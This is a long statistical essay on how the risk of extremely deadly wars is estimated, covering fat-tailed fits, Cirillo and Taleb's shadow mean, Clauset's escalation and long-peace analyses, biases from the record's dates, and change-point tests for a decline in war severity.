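The zero arises because the shape parameter ξ can be negative. When it is, the curve assigns no probability to wars above a finite size, which in this fit is below extinction. There is a theoretical case for allowing negative values. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution. War deaths also have an upper limit, which a power law can't represent.

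But little evidence supports this stopping point. The worst tenth of 199 years is about 20 years, and these are not independent, because a major war lasts several years and each year is likely to resemble the one before. The World Wars cover twelve calendar years between them, so they may account for more than half the sample. Combatant deaths averaged about 0.1% of world population per year in both wars. A cluster of years just below the maximum makes the tail appear to end there, even if those years come from only two wars.

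The fitting method adds to the doubt. It minimised squared errors on a histogram of the logarithms, using the square root of the number of observations as the number of bars, so 20 years of data gave only four or five bars. Curves with very different tails can match so few bars almost perfectly. The theorem about generalised Pareto curves also holds only in the limit of very high thresholds, and nobody knows how close the war record is to that limit. An exact zero from one best-fitting curve leaves out this uncertainty.

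Combining many fitted curves gives very different estimates depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. Across the 100 best-fitting of the 111 curve types in a standard software library, the median extinction risk is 6.36 × 10^−14 per year, or about once in 16 trillion years. The mean is 0.132% per year, about 20 billion times higher.

Supporters of the median point out that one bad curve can dominate a mean. In one ordering of these curves, the first 33 have a mean risk of about 10^−13, and adding a thirty-fourth with a risk of 0.0219% raises it to 6 × 10^−6. But if the curves are competing hypotheses and only one can be right, the rules of probability require averaging their risks, weighted by how likely each curve is to be right. If the power law, with its annual risk of 0.0122%, has a 1% chance of being right, the overall risk is at least 1.2 × 10^−6 per year, nearly 20 million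 times the median.

The weighted mean is therefore the right kind of average, but equal weights are arbitrary. A software library contains the curves that programmers found useful, and a shape included in several similar versions would be counted several times. The weights should depend on how well each curve fits the individual events and on what researchers know about wars. Because there are so few large wars, the fit will not determine the weights precisely, and the answer will depend mostly on the prior weight given to fat tails.

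The same method, applied to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, would make an impact that kills a billion people look essentially impossible, although craters and telescope surveys provide independent evidence about large impacts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the worst war year came within a factor of 330 of extinction, while the asteroid record falls short of it by a factor of at least ten million. But it still shows why a tiny probability extrapolated from a harmless period shouldn't outweigh other evidence.

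### Building in the upper limit

The cap that Cirillo and Taleb placed at the world population is an alternative, because it fixes the limit in advance and leaves the data to determine the tail below it. Scaling to the population of 2015 turns the 73 million deaths of the Second World War into about 228 million. Cirillo and Taleb then transform each scaled size y into a new value z:

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

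Here L is the threshold, 145,000 casualties, and H is the world population, 7.2 billion. At the threshold, z equals y. As y approaches H, the fraction approaches zero and z goes to infinity, so the transformed data have no upper limit and ordinary fat-tailed methods apply to them.

For nearly every conflict on record, the transformation changes very little:

| Scaled casualties, y | Transformed value, z |
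|---|---|
| 228 million (Second World War) | 232 million |
| 1.35 billion (Three Kingdoms, third-century China) | 1.50 billion |
| 3.6 billion, half the world | 5.0 billion |
| 7.1 billion | 31 billion |

Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed values and get a ξ of 1.59, almost the same as without the transformation. When they convert the fitted curve back to real casualties, it has a fat tail over the observed range and reaches zero at the world population.

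They call the mean of this curve the shadow mean, because it includes possible conflicts that the record doesn't contain. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled casualties, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, 2.08 times the simple average of 17.7 million. For unscaled data, it is between 1.6 and 7.5 times the simple average. Raising H to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact population matters little.

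The figure of 36.9 million is less exact than it looks, because putting the published ξ and σ into the published formula gives about 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the simple average. More importantly, about three-fifths of that mean comes from conflicts deadlier, relative to world population, than any on record. If some political or physical obstacle capped wars at 2 billion deaths instead of 7.2 billion, the same parameters would give a shadow mean of about 19 million, hardly above the simple average.

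Capping the curve at the world population gives it a finite mean but leaves most of the extrapolation in place. The cap rules out impossible death tolls, but it only reduces the share of conflicts above the threshold that would kill at least 90% of humanity from about 1 in 520 to about 1 in 930. Whether the tail starts falling faster below that limit depends on how wars grow, which can't be determined from casualty totals alone.

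### How wars become large

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tried to separate these explanations using yearly battle deaths for conflicts from 1946 to 2008. If x_t is the number of deaths in year t, the next year's number is

x_(t+1) = λ_t × x_t

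The escalation factor λ_t is above 1 when fighting intensifies and below 1 when it subsides. A war's total size is the sum of its yearly deaths, so it depends on the deaths in the first year, the number of years the war lasts and the escalation factors from year to year.

The researchers measured 1,415 factors from 188 civil wars. The most common value was 1, meaning no change, partly because the source often spread a total evenly over several years. The remaining values were widely and almost symmetrically distributed, so a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Each additional year of war carried roughly a 10% chance that deaths would at least double and a 1% chance that they would increase at least tenfold.

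Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to subside the next year, and this tendency strengthened with size. Interstate wars showed no such tendency, possibly because states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, while rebels soon run out of people and money.

Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars to test whether escalation explains their sizes. For each simulated war, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the real data, then drew an escalation factor for each following year from conflicts of similar intensity. The simulated sizes closely matched the real distribution without any fitted parameters. When every year was instead as deadly as the first, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

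The test for interstate wars was less direct, because the yearly data contain only 97 factors from 18 such wars. The researchers borrowed the civil-war factors, removed the tendency of large wars to subside, and multiplied the first-year tolls by 20. This produced somewhat too few of the very largest wars. When they applied escalation twice per year, the results closely matched the 95 interstate wars since 1823, while a model without escalation produced no large wars.

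These results support escalation as an important cause of large wars, but the interstate model has more freedom to fit the data than the civil-war one. The researchers chose the factor of 20 and the doubled escalation to suit interstate wars, and several other variants matched the same data about as well. In the 2025 version, Clauset and colleagues called escalation "both a necessary and sufficient explanation" for large wars. In the final version, published in August 2026, they are more cautious in the abstract about the power law among interstate wars, and they call escalation without a brake "a plausible mechanism" for it.

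The model can produce a curve close to a power law or a log-normal, depending on how long wars last and how widely the escalation factors vary, so it can't be used to decide between them either. Repeated multiplication over a fixed, large number of years would tend to produce log-normal sizes. But real wars last for different lengths of time, and mixing short and long ones changes the shape and can fatten the tail.

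Its clearest implication for very large wars is that size alone may not stop an interstate war from growing. If the chance of another tenfold increase is the same at 10,000 deaths a year as at a million, an analyst has no reason to make the tail fall off faster just beyond the largest war on record. However, the evidence comes from interstate wars since 1946, all far smaller than the Second World War, and the model includes no limit set by population or military capacity. Escalation factors could still shrink at hundreds of millions of deaths, as they do in civil wars at a much smaller scale.

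## How the length and dates of the record change the estimate

Even if war never changed, historians who studied different periods would report different largest wars, average death tolls and rates of catastrophe. Testing whether war has changed requires knowing how large these differences would be. We can isolate them by assuming that wars begin at a constant rate and that their sizes always follow the same distribution. Clauset's fit has an α of 1.53, with 51 wars above 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years, or 0.28 per year.

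### The largest war on record

If wars of size s or more occur at a rate of λ(s) per year, a record of T years contains none of them with probability e^(−λ(s)T). This is also the probability that the largest war on record is smaller than s. It equals one half when λ(s)T is ln 2, or about 0.69, and solving for s gives the median size of the largest war:

median maximum = x_min × (λ(x_min) × T / 0.69)^(1/(α − 1))

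With α = 1.53, the power 1/(α − 1) is about 1.89, so doubling the number of years multiplies the typical maximum by about 3.7, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the maximum by about 77. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same growth for the mean of the maximum, but that mean is infinite when α is 2 or less, so the median is the better measure for wars.

| Length of record | Expected wars above 7,061 deaths | Median largest war | Range covering 80% of such records |
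|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.8 | 100,000 | 10,000 to 3.5 million |
| 25 years | 7 | 560,000 | 58,000 to 20 million |
| 50 years | 14 | 2.1 million | 215,000 to 73 million |
| 100 years | 28 | 7.7 million | 800,000 to 270 million |
| 181 years | 51 | 23.5 million | 2.4 million to 820 million |

The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, is slightly smaller than the typical largest war in a 181-year record. In about 44% of such records, the largest war would be smaller than that. A longer record doesn't make the size of the largest war more predictable, because the top of the range is about 340 times the bottom however long the record is.

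Suppose instead that war sizes followed a thin-tailed curve, such as an exponential in which half of all wars above 10,000 deaths also exceed 40,000. Doubling the length of the record would then add 30,000 deaths to the typical maximum, however long the record already was, and going from a decade to a century would add only about 100,000. A planner could use the worst event of one decade as a rough guide to the worst of a century. With a tail as fat as that of wars, doing so would be a serious mistake.

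If the process is stationary and wars are independent, the largest war of a long period is equally likely to begin in any of its years, whatever the shape of the tail. The chance that the next 50 years will bring a larger war than any in the previous 181 is therefore 50/231, or about 22%. The tail determines how far a new record would exceed the old one. With α = 1.53, a record-breaking war has an even chance of being at least 3.7 times as large as the old maximum and a 30% chance of being at least ten times as large.

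### Averages from a short record

The average size of wars in a short record is usually too low because the record usually misses the rare, very large wars. In a simplified example, one in 61 of the wars above the threshold kills 16.6 million soldiers and each of the others kills 20,000, so the true mean is about 290,000. A 50-year record with 14 wars has a 79% chance of containing no giant war, in which case its average is 20,000, about a fifteenth of the true mean. If it contains at least one, its average is at least 1.2 million, about four times the true mean.

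Statisticians call the sample average unbiased because, over all possible records, its rare large overestimates exactly balance its frequent underestimates. That is little help to someone who has only one record. Real wars come in many sizes, so their average can fall between these extremes, but it is still usually too low and occasionally far too high.

Clauset warns that averages of fat-tailed data can drift for long periods in ways that look like a trend. If the first 14 wars in the simplified world include one giant, their average is 1.2 million. After 14 more wars, all ordinary, the running average is about 610,000, and after another 14 it is about 415,000. The severity of war would appear to fall steadily for a century, even though the process that generates wars had not changed.

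Estimates of α are affected less, because they depend on the logarithms of war sizes, so a single giant war changes them only modestly. But they have a small bias towards thin tails. With n wars above a known threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α − 1 is on average n/(n − 1) times its true value. For 14 wars and a true α of 1.53, the average estimate of α is 1.57, which lengthens the estimated return period of a war like the Second World War by more than a third. For five wars, the average estimate is 1.66, which nearly triples the return period.

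### Long periods without a giant war

At Clauset's rate of one war as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years, the chance of 80 years without one is e^(−80/161), or about 61%. A gap of that length is more likely than not even if the risk has never changed. Under a constant rate, the expected wait after 80 quiet years is still 161 years, so a long gap does not make another such war overdue.

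Cirillo and Taleb make a similar argument about conflicts with at least 5 million deaths. The waits between them average 93 years and vary widely, so 60 years without one is far too little evidence that the risk has fallen. At a constant rate of one per 93 years, there is a 52% chance that a given 60-year period has none.

Counting wars instead of years leads to the same conclusion. A list that includes civil wars has 362 wars from the early nineteenth century to 1945, and two of them, the World Wars, were by far the largest. That suggests a chance of about 0.006 that any given war will grow that large. With this chance, a run of 200 wars would include no giant war about 30% of the time, compared with 98% if the chance were 0.0001. Such a run is therefore unsurprising in either case, although the risk is sixty times higher in the first.

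A record with no events in T years still sets an upper limit on the rate, of about 3/T per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events would be e^(−3), or 5%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a side effect that none of the n patients in a trial experienced. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Historians would not have missed another war as large as the Second World War, so for wars of that size only the length of the record matters.

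After 80 years without such a war, the limit is 0.0375 per year, or one war every 27 years. That excludes only rates far above any serious estimate. Excluding a rate of one per 161 years would take about 480 years without such a war. The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can make side effects that nobody observed in trials appear more common than they are.

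Quiet years are also weak evidence that very large wars have become rarer or impossible. Eighty years without a war as large as the Second World War would be certain if such wars had become impossible and 61% likely if nothing had changed, so the observation raises the odds that they are impossible by a factor of only 1.6. For the more modest claim that their rate has halved, the factor is 1.3. Someone who is confident that such wars are over must base most of that confidence on other evidence, such as the effects of nuclear deterrence, trade or alliances.

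### Clauset's simulation of the long peace

Somewhat smaller wars are more common, so they offer a better test. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, used them to examine the "long peace", the scarcity of large interstate wars since the Second World War. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, and about a quarter of his 95 wars were that large. Coulson, in *Likelihood of Major War*, cites this threshold as an example of an arbitrary lower bound, but Clauset got similar results with other large thresholds.

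Nineteen large wars began in 1823–1939, or one every 6.2 years, ten of them from 1914 onwards. Only five began in 1940–2003, or one every 12.8 years. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a pattern, Clauset simulated histories that kept the starting years of all 95 wars but redrew each war's size at random from the record, so that a war was equally likely to be large in any period.

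About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Fewer, about 11%, had ten or more large wars within 27 years, as in the violent period that came before. Neither pattern is strong evidence that the process producing wars changed.

The 62% figure is the chance of finding such a calm somewhere in the record. The chance is much lower for a single period chosen in advance. At a constant rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, a 64-year period would contain 8.5 on average, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%.

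The relevant probability depends on why the analyst chose the years after 1940. If the only reason is that they turned out to be peaceful, the right comparison is with the quietest stretch of each simulated history. But a political scientist might argue that nuclear weapons and the United Nations made 1945 a natural dividing line, whatever followed, in which case the lower figure would be closer to the right one. That figure still doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, but it makes the long peace look less routine than 62% does.

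Clauset also estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years, depending on the version of the model, to become statistically significant. He extended the simulations beyond 2003 at the historical rate of new wars and compared them with a future in which large wars continued to begin every 12.8 years. He counted the calm as significant once 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than this future. Even if no large war occurred after 2003, he found, the calm would become significant only a few decades sooner.

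These waits are long partly because large wars provide little information. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, from 8.5 per 64 years to about 4.2, a test at the 5% level would have only a 39% chance of detecting the change, because it would require three or fewer large wars in 64 years. Spagat and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests of whether wars became rarer after 1950. For wars that begin at a rate of 0.59 per year, a 30% drop in that rate would produce a significant result less than half the time.

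Clauset concludes that any change after the Second World War "cannot have been a dramatic shift". That is too strong if a halving counts as dramatic, because his data would probably not reveal one. The 5% standard is only a convention, and as evidence of a change built up over the coming century, a reasonable person could find it persuasive well before it met that standard.

*University of Colorado Boulder's Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* quotes Clauset's remark that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the violence of the early twentieth century. The quiet decades did bring the average back down, but in a stationary process with independent wars, a violent generation does not make the next one any more peaceful.

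### Where the record begins and ends

Correlates of War nominally begins in 1816, but Spagat and colleagues note that its first interstate war is the Franco-Spanish War of 1823. The record therefore starts just after the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815 and were among the deadliest of the century. Leaving them out makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful and any later decline look smaller. Project Mars, the alternative list, starts in 1800 and includes them, but any starting date leaves out some great war shortly before it, and this one omits the French Revolutionary Wars and the Seven Years' War.

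The estimate also depends on how each war is dated. Clauset dates wars by the year they began, so all 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War are counted in 1939, although most of the soldiers died later. His long peace begins in 1940, and starting it a year earlier would include the deadliest war on record. Dating wars by their first year also puts the Korean War of 1950–53 in the earlier period when Spagat and colleagues compare the years up to 1950 with those after.

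Clauset's record stops in 2003, and the edition of Correlates of War that he used stops in 2007, so neither includes the war in Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated that 450,000 Russian and 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed since February 2022 (Cooper, 2026, *Troop Casualties in Ukraine War Top 2 Million, Study Finds*).

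More recent figures for Russia are higher. *Mediazona's Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) used records that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency. The records show at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September 2026, and Mediazona, a Russian news outlet, puts the toll at around 700,000 with the missing included. *Meduza's At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026), from Mediazona's partner in the analysis, gives a toll of at least 720,000. Adding the Ukrainian deaths to these figures implies a total of roughly 600,000 to 850,000.

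A war of this size fits the stationary model well. Clauset's curve implies an interstate war with at least 600,000 battle deaths about every 37 years and one with at least 850,000 about every 45 years.

If the war in Ukraine is the only interstate war since 2003 above the threshold of 7,061 deaths, extending the record to 2026 gives 52 such wars in 204 years. Their rate falls by about 10%, from 0.28 to 0.25 per year. But the war in Ukraine is much larger than a typical war above the threshold, so α also falls, from 1.53 to about 1.515. The two changes almost cancel, and the return period of a war like the Second World War falls only from about 218 years to about 214.

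This calculation treats the Ukraine war as finished, but Russia's assault was still under way when Cooper wrote in July 2026. For a war in progress, the analyst knows only that its final size will be at least its current size. The maximum-likelihood formula can allow for this by including the war's logarithm in the sum but leaving the war out of the count n. That lowers α to about 1.505 and the return period to just under 200 years. Treating an unfinished war as finished makes the estimated tail too thin, and the error is greater when several large wars are unfinished at the end of the record.

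The extension may slightly strengthen the case that large wars have become rarer during the long peace, even though it adds the deadliest interstate war in decades. If Ukraine is also the only interstate war since 2003 with at least 26,625 battle deaths, six wars of that size have begun since 1940, or one every 14.5 years. That rate is lower than before because the longer record also adds two decades in which few large wars began. With the overall rate recalculated, the chance of so few large wars in a period chosen in advance falls from about 15% to about 9%. This test ignores how far each war exceeds the threshold.

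### Extending the process into the past

A stationary model also applies to the years before the record starts. In the *Nautilus* article "Here's Why Our Postwar 'Long Peace' Is Fragile," Clauset discusses his median forecast of 1,339 years until a war with a billion battle deaths. The formula for exceedance rates gives a similar median wait of about 1,320 years, based on an average of one such war every 1,900 years.

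He also gives a 5% chance that the war comes within 400 years and a 95% chance that it comes within 11,000. This range may describe how much the forecast varies between fitted models. It can't give percentiles of the wait at a single constant rate, because with a median wait of 1,339 years, 5% of waits would be shorter than about 100 years.

Human history is long enough that a stable process of this kind should probably have produced a war with a billion deaths already. Since it hasn't, Clauset infers that the rules of conflict have changed at some point, though not in the past 200 years. A simpler explanation is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. The example still shows that a stationary model that fits two centuries of data well can, when extended far beyond that record, imply events that were physically impossible in earlier centuries.

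### Choosing the dates after seeing the data

All these probabilities hold only if the analyst chose the dates without regard to what happened. In practice, people are more likely to study disasters after one has occurred, and peace after a long calm. The table shows how a simple count of wars as deadly as the Second World War depends on when the record ends.

| Record | Wars that large | Average years per war | Return periods consistent with the count |
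|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1938 | 0 | none observed | 39 years or more |
| 1823–1945 | 1 | 123 | 22 to 4,900 years |
| 1823–2003 | 1 | 181 | 32 to 7,200 years |
| 1823–2025 | 1 | 203 | 36 to 8,000 years |

The first row uses the rule of three and the others use 95% confidence intervals for a single event. The intervals are wide because one event provides very little information about a rate. If we assume a power law with a known threshold, fitting all 51 large wars narrows the range for 1823–2003 to roughly 70 to 700 years.

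Ending the record at a disaster tends to inflate the estimated rate. If the record stops at the nth event, dividing n by the number of years gives, on average, n/(n − 1) times the true rate, which is 25% too high with five events. Using n − 1 in place of n removes the bias. When n is 1, the corrected rate is zero, which is not a sensible estimate, so a record that ends with its first disaster is a very poor basis for estimating how often such disasters occur.

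If disasters such as giant wars occur at a constant rate, starting the record at one of them does not by itself bias the estimate, provided that the analyst leaves that first event out of the count. The wait until the next one has the same distribution from that date as from any other. The bias comes from searching the record for a start date that makes the following years look unusual. Someone who tries 1945, 1950 and 1965 and reports only the most striking result is more likely to report a chance pattern than someone who chose one date in advance.

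Searching the data for a dividing date can overstate the evidence for a change. In Hjort's work at the University of Oslo, a comparison of war sizes before and after 1965, a date his analysis had picked out, gave a p-value of 0.007, while a test that accounted for all the possible dates gave 0.06. Formal change-point tests try to make this correction.

### One war or several

The choice of dates also affects what counts as a single war. Correlates of War lists the fighting between Japan and China that began in 1937 separately from the Second World War, and it divides the Vietnam War into phases, with the second starting in February 1965. Historians could reasonably choose different boundaries, which would change the number of wars, their sizes and the gaps between them.

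Splitting one giant war into several smaller ones can raise the estimated frequency of giant wars. If a historian split the Second World War into five wars with 3.3 million battle deaths each, a simple count would find no war of 16.6 million deaths in 181 years. But the record would then have five very large wars instead of one, and α would fall from 1.53 to about 1.46. The fitted curve would imply a war of 16.6 million deaths every 118 years, compared with every 218 before the split.

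This result is misleading because the formula treats the five wars as independent draws from the distribution of war sizes, even though they share the same causes and begin within a few years of each other. The standard error of α also shrinks, although the historian has learned nothing new. Combining related conflicts avoids this problem. Cirillo and Taleb defend treating the Second World War as one event because the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France were clearly connected. They also argue that the wars on their list look like random, independent events only after related conflicts are combined.

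Combining too many conflicts into one event creates artificially large wars, such as the Mongol invasions. Historians do this more often for distant centuries, and Cirillo and Taleb point out that this can exaggerate the severity of ancient and medieval wars. If the record combines long series of old wars but lists modern ones separately, war will seem to have become less deadly even if the process that generates wars has not changed.

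The proposed 25-year limit on the length of a single war would split an 80-year conflict into three. Applying one rule to every century keeps the definition of a war consistent over time, but the parts of a split war still depend on each other. An analyst can repeat the estimate with several limits. If the return period of a giant war varies across these limits by more than its confidence interval, the definition of a war adds more uncertainty than the number of wars on record.

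## Testing whether war became less severe

Clauset's estimate of α uses wars from 1823 onwards. A long record makes the estimate more precise, but it helps a forecaster only if nineteenth-century wars came from the same process as today's wars. If wars became smaller or rarer at some date, including the earlier wars biases the estimate of present risk. Statisticians call such a date a change point, and they disagree about whether the war record contains one.

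### How a change-point test works

Comparing the average size of wars before and after some date fails as a test of whether war became less severe, because averages of fat-tailed data vary so much by chance. Even if α is 1.53 throughout, when the record is divided into halves with equal numbers of wars, there is about an even chance that the average war in one half is at least five times as deadly as in the other. Tests for a change in variance are even less reliable, because squaring the sizes gives the largest war even more weight.

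Fagan and colleagues showed that standard methods can fail badly. They simulated 600 events in which α changed only once, rising from 2.05 to 2.55 in the middle, and applied the methods from a widely used software package. Most did not detect exactly one change. One method, designed to detect shifts in the mean and variance of bell-shaped data, reported 50 or more changes.

More reliable tests use logarithms or ranks, which limit the influence of a single giant war. For a power law with a known threshold, a typical test has four steps:

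1. Choose a candidate date and fit one power law to the wars before it and another to the wars after it.
2. Measure how much better two curves fit than one. If m is the average of ln(x/x_min) over all n wars, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the n₁ earlier and n₂ later wars, the log-likelihood improves by n ln m − n₁ ln m₁ − n₂ ln m₂.
3. Repeat this for every date and keep the one with the largest improvement.
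4. Simulate many records with no change, run the same search on each, and count how often the improvement is as large as the real one.

Without the fourth step, nearly any record would appear to contain a change, because two curves always fit at least as well as one.

### The same exponent before and after 1945

According to Spagat and colleagues, Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted one power law to interstate wars up to the Second World War and another to the wars since, without searching for a date when severity might have changed. Neither could reject the hypothesis that the exponent was the same in both periods, and both took this as a sign of continuity.

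Spagat and his co-authors used a simulation to test how much evidence such a result provides. They drew 200 samples of 50 wars from power laws with an α of 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 and a threshold of 1,000 deaths, then estimated α from each sample. When the true value was 1.7, about 15% of the estimates fell below 1.6. Most researchers would consider such an estimate indistinguishable from Clauset's 1.53.

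Yet the two exponents imply very different risks. In the simulated data, wars with more than 100,000 deaths were 2.4 times as frequent at an α of 1.5 as at 1.7. Wars with more than a million deaths were 4 times as frequent, and wars with more than 10 million were 8.7 times as frequent. The last figure is partly noise, because the simulation produced few wars that large when α was 1.7, and the exact formula gives 6.3.

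Samples of 50 are also larger than the real ones, since only 17 interstate wars since 1945 exceed the tail threshold. With 34 wars before the dividing line and 17 after it, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a rise in α from 1.5 to 1.7 only about a fifth of the time. A null result would therefore occur in 95% of cases if α had stayed the same and in about 80% if it had risen to 1.7. Such a result raises the odds of no change, relative to that rise, by a factor of only 1.2, so it is very weak evidence that the severity of war has stayed the same.

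### A change in 1965

Hjort, at the University of Oslo, searched for the date that best divides Clauset's 51 large wars and found 7 February 1965, the start of the Vietnam War's second phase. The table gives his exponents and the return periods they imply for a war with 16.6 million battle deaths, the toll of the Second World War.

| Period | Large wars | α | Share of large wars that reach 16.6 million | Return period |
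|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823 to January 1965 | 37 | 1.45 | 1 in 33 | about 130 years |
| February 1965 to 2003 | 14 | 1.93 | 1 in 1,300 | about 3,700 years |
| Whole record | 51 | 1.53 | 1 in 61 | about 220 years |

If the change is real, an estimate from the whole record overstates the present risk by a factor of about 17. But 14 wars are too few to measure the new exponent well. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5, and the return period ranges from about 140 years to more than 200,000 years. An analyst who discards the older wars to avoid bias therefore has almost no information about the far tail.

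The evidence for the change is also weaker than Hjort's p-values of 0.007 and 0.06 suggest. For the split at 1965, his published averages imply a p-value of about 0.02; swapping the sizes of the two groups in the calculation gives 0.007. The split improves the log-likelihood by about 2.4, and by a standard approximation about 30% of records with no real change would contain a split at least that good. Hjort's general test for any kind of change did not reject constancy, and his p-value of 0.06 came from a version with weights tuned to detect this type of change.

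Céline Cunen, then a doctoral student who worked on the analysis with Hjort, was similarly cautious. She said that 1965 was the clearest change point in the data but not "bomb-proof" (Røsjø, 2018, *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*).

The war in Ukraine further weakens the case that war became less severe. Adding it at about 725,000 battle deaths lowers the exponent after 1965 from 1.93 to about 1.76. It also raises the p-value for the split from about 0.02 to 0.06, before any allowance for the search.

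### A change in 1950

The Oslo group then modelled wars of every size. In Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the most likely change point among all 95 interstate wars is 1950, the start of the Korean War. Cunen and Hjort (2026), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, give the curve they used. With one letter changed to avoid confusion with α, the share of wars with no more than z deaths is

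F(z) = (u / (1 + u))^a, where u = ((z − 1,000) / μ)^θ

Here μ sets the scale, and the parameter a mainly affects the shape of the curve among smaller wars. For very large wars, θ is the tail index, α − 1. All three parameters can change at the change point.

This approach uses the 44 wars that Clauset's fit leaves out, which gives it more power to detect a change. But those wars are all small, so the test can find a change among ordinary wars even if the far tail stayed the same.

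Cunen (2018), in *Wars and Whales*, explains how the group measured the uncertainty about when the change happened. For each possible date, they simulated many records with a change at that point and compared their fit with that of the real record. Dates that fit about as well as the best one remain plausible. In the war data these include 1939 and 1965, so the method does not clearly distinguish a change at the start of the Second World War from one during the Vietnam War.

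The method assumes exactly one change occurred, and it returns a best date even when there was none. Cunen therefore recommends also estimating the size of the change. The group compared the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed, before and after the change. Hjort (2022), in *The CAS Year*, reports a p-value of 0.022 for a change in the upper quartile and no significant change in the median.

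This is better evidence than the 1965 split, but it concerns moderately large wars. In Clauset's data, a quarter of the wars had more than about 27,000 battle deaths, and the Second World War had more than 600 times that many.

Cunen and Hjort also tried to narrow down the date by tracking how often the word "anti-war" appeared in books each year from 1823 to 2003. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who argues that violence has declined, suggested this approach. They then combined the likely change points in the two series, using weights that depend partly on judgement. A change in vocabulary might help to date a change in attitudes, but it can't show that wars became smaller.

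### Several changes

A test that allows only one change can give misleading results when the record has a violent period in the middle. Fagan and colleagues therefore used a method that allows any number of changes and does not assume a power law. It compares the whole distribution of sizes in each period, with extra emphasis on the largest events. A penalty for each added change keeps the method from dividing the record too finely.

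The researchers ran the method with two different penalties because neither was reliable alone. In simulated series with no change, the more sensitive version detected three or more changes about 64% of the time, and the less sensitive version detected at least one about 45% of the time. The researchers are most confident in changes that both versions detect.

Even real changes are hard to date. In the test with one change among 600 events, only about a third of the changes the sensitive version reported were within eight events of the true change, a span of roughly three years in the war record. A result such as 1946 is therefore better read as "around the 1940s" than as a particular year.

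For all wars in Correlates of War, including civil and colonial wars, both versions found changes in 1913 and 1946. For Kristian Gleditsch's longer list, the two versions gave less consistent results, with possible changes in 1912, 1936, 1946 and 1994. Neither version found a convincing change among wars between non-state groups.

The dates 1913 and 1946 suggest an unusually violent period that began and ended, rather than a long decline. A test with a single change around 1950 groups the World Wars with the nineteenth century and compares both with the present. If the World Wars were the exception, today's risk might be similar to that of the nineteenth century, and an estimate from the whole record would be too high. But such a period could recur, and a forecaster estimating the long-run rate of giant wars can't leave out the only decades that produced them.

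### Which wars are on the list

Most of these tests rely on Correlates of War, which covers the nineteenth century poorly because it leaves out states that Britain and France did not recognise. Spagat and colleagues note that its interstate list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The list also shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. Omitting these early wars can hide a later decline in severity.

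Some of the death counts are also wrong. Correlates of War lists the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 as the third-largest interstate war, but its count of battle deaths is at least twice the likely number. Halving that count would raise Hjort's exponent for the years after 1965 from 1.93 to about 1.97, which slightly strengthens the case for a decline.

Project Mars contains 252 wars, compared with 95 in the interstate list. It includes any war with at least 500 battlefield deaths in which organised armies fought along recognisable front lines. That covers several large civil wars, including those in the United States, Russia, Spain and China. It excludes purely guerrilla wars, so a fall in the count could partly reflect a shift towards other kinds of fighting.

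The table combines the published rates and counts, using the low estimates of deaths.

| Period | Wars begun | Wars per year | Wars with more than 100,000 killed in action | Average years between these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | about 150 | 1.5 | 3 | 33 |
| 1900–1950 | about 53 | 1.04 | 7 | 7 |
| 1951–2011 | 49 | 0.80 | 4 | 15 |

At the average rate for 1800–1950, about 82 wars would have begun in 1951–2011 instead of 49. Spagat and colleagues calculate that the probability of so few wars would be below 0.0001 if the rate had not changed. They treat the earlier rate as exactly known. Allowing for its uncertainty raises the probability to about 0.0007, which is still very strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent.

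The evidence for a break specifically in 1950 is weaker. The rate had already fallen by about 30% between the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. When the years after 1950 are compared only with 1900–1950, the published p-value is 0.07. Spagat and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis to estimate the probability that the rate fell, which was 91% with starting assumptions based on 1800–1950 and 79% with assumptions based on 1900–1950.

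The evidence is weaker for larger wars. For wars with more than 4,178 deaths, the median for the whole record, the published p-value is a little above 0.03, or about 0.06 with the same allowance for uncertainty. Wars with more than 100,000 deaths began about once every 15 years in both 1800–1950 and 1951–2011. These counts show no sign of a fall, but they can't rule out a substantial one, because if the rate had halved after 1950, there would still have been about a 14% chance of four or more such wars beginning by 2011.

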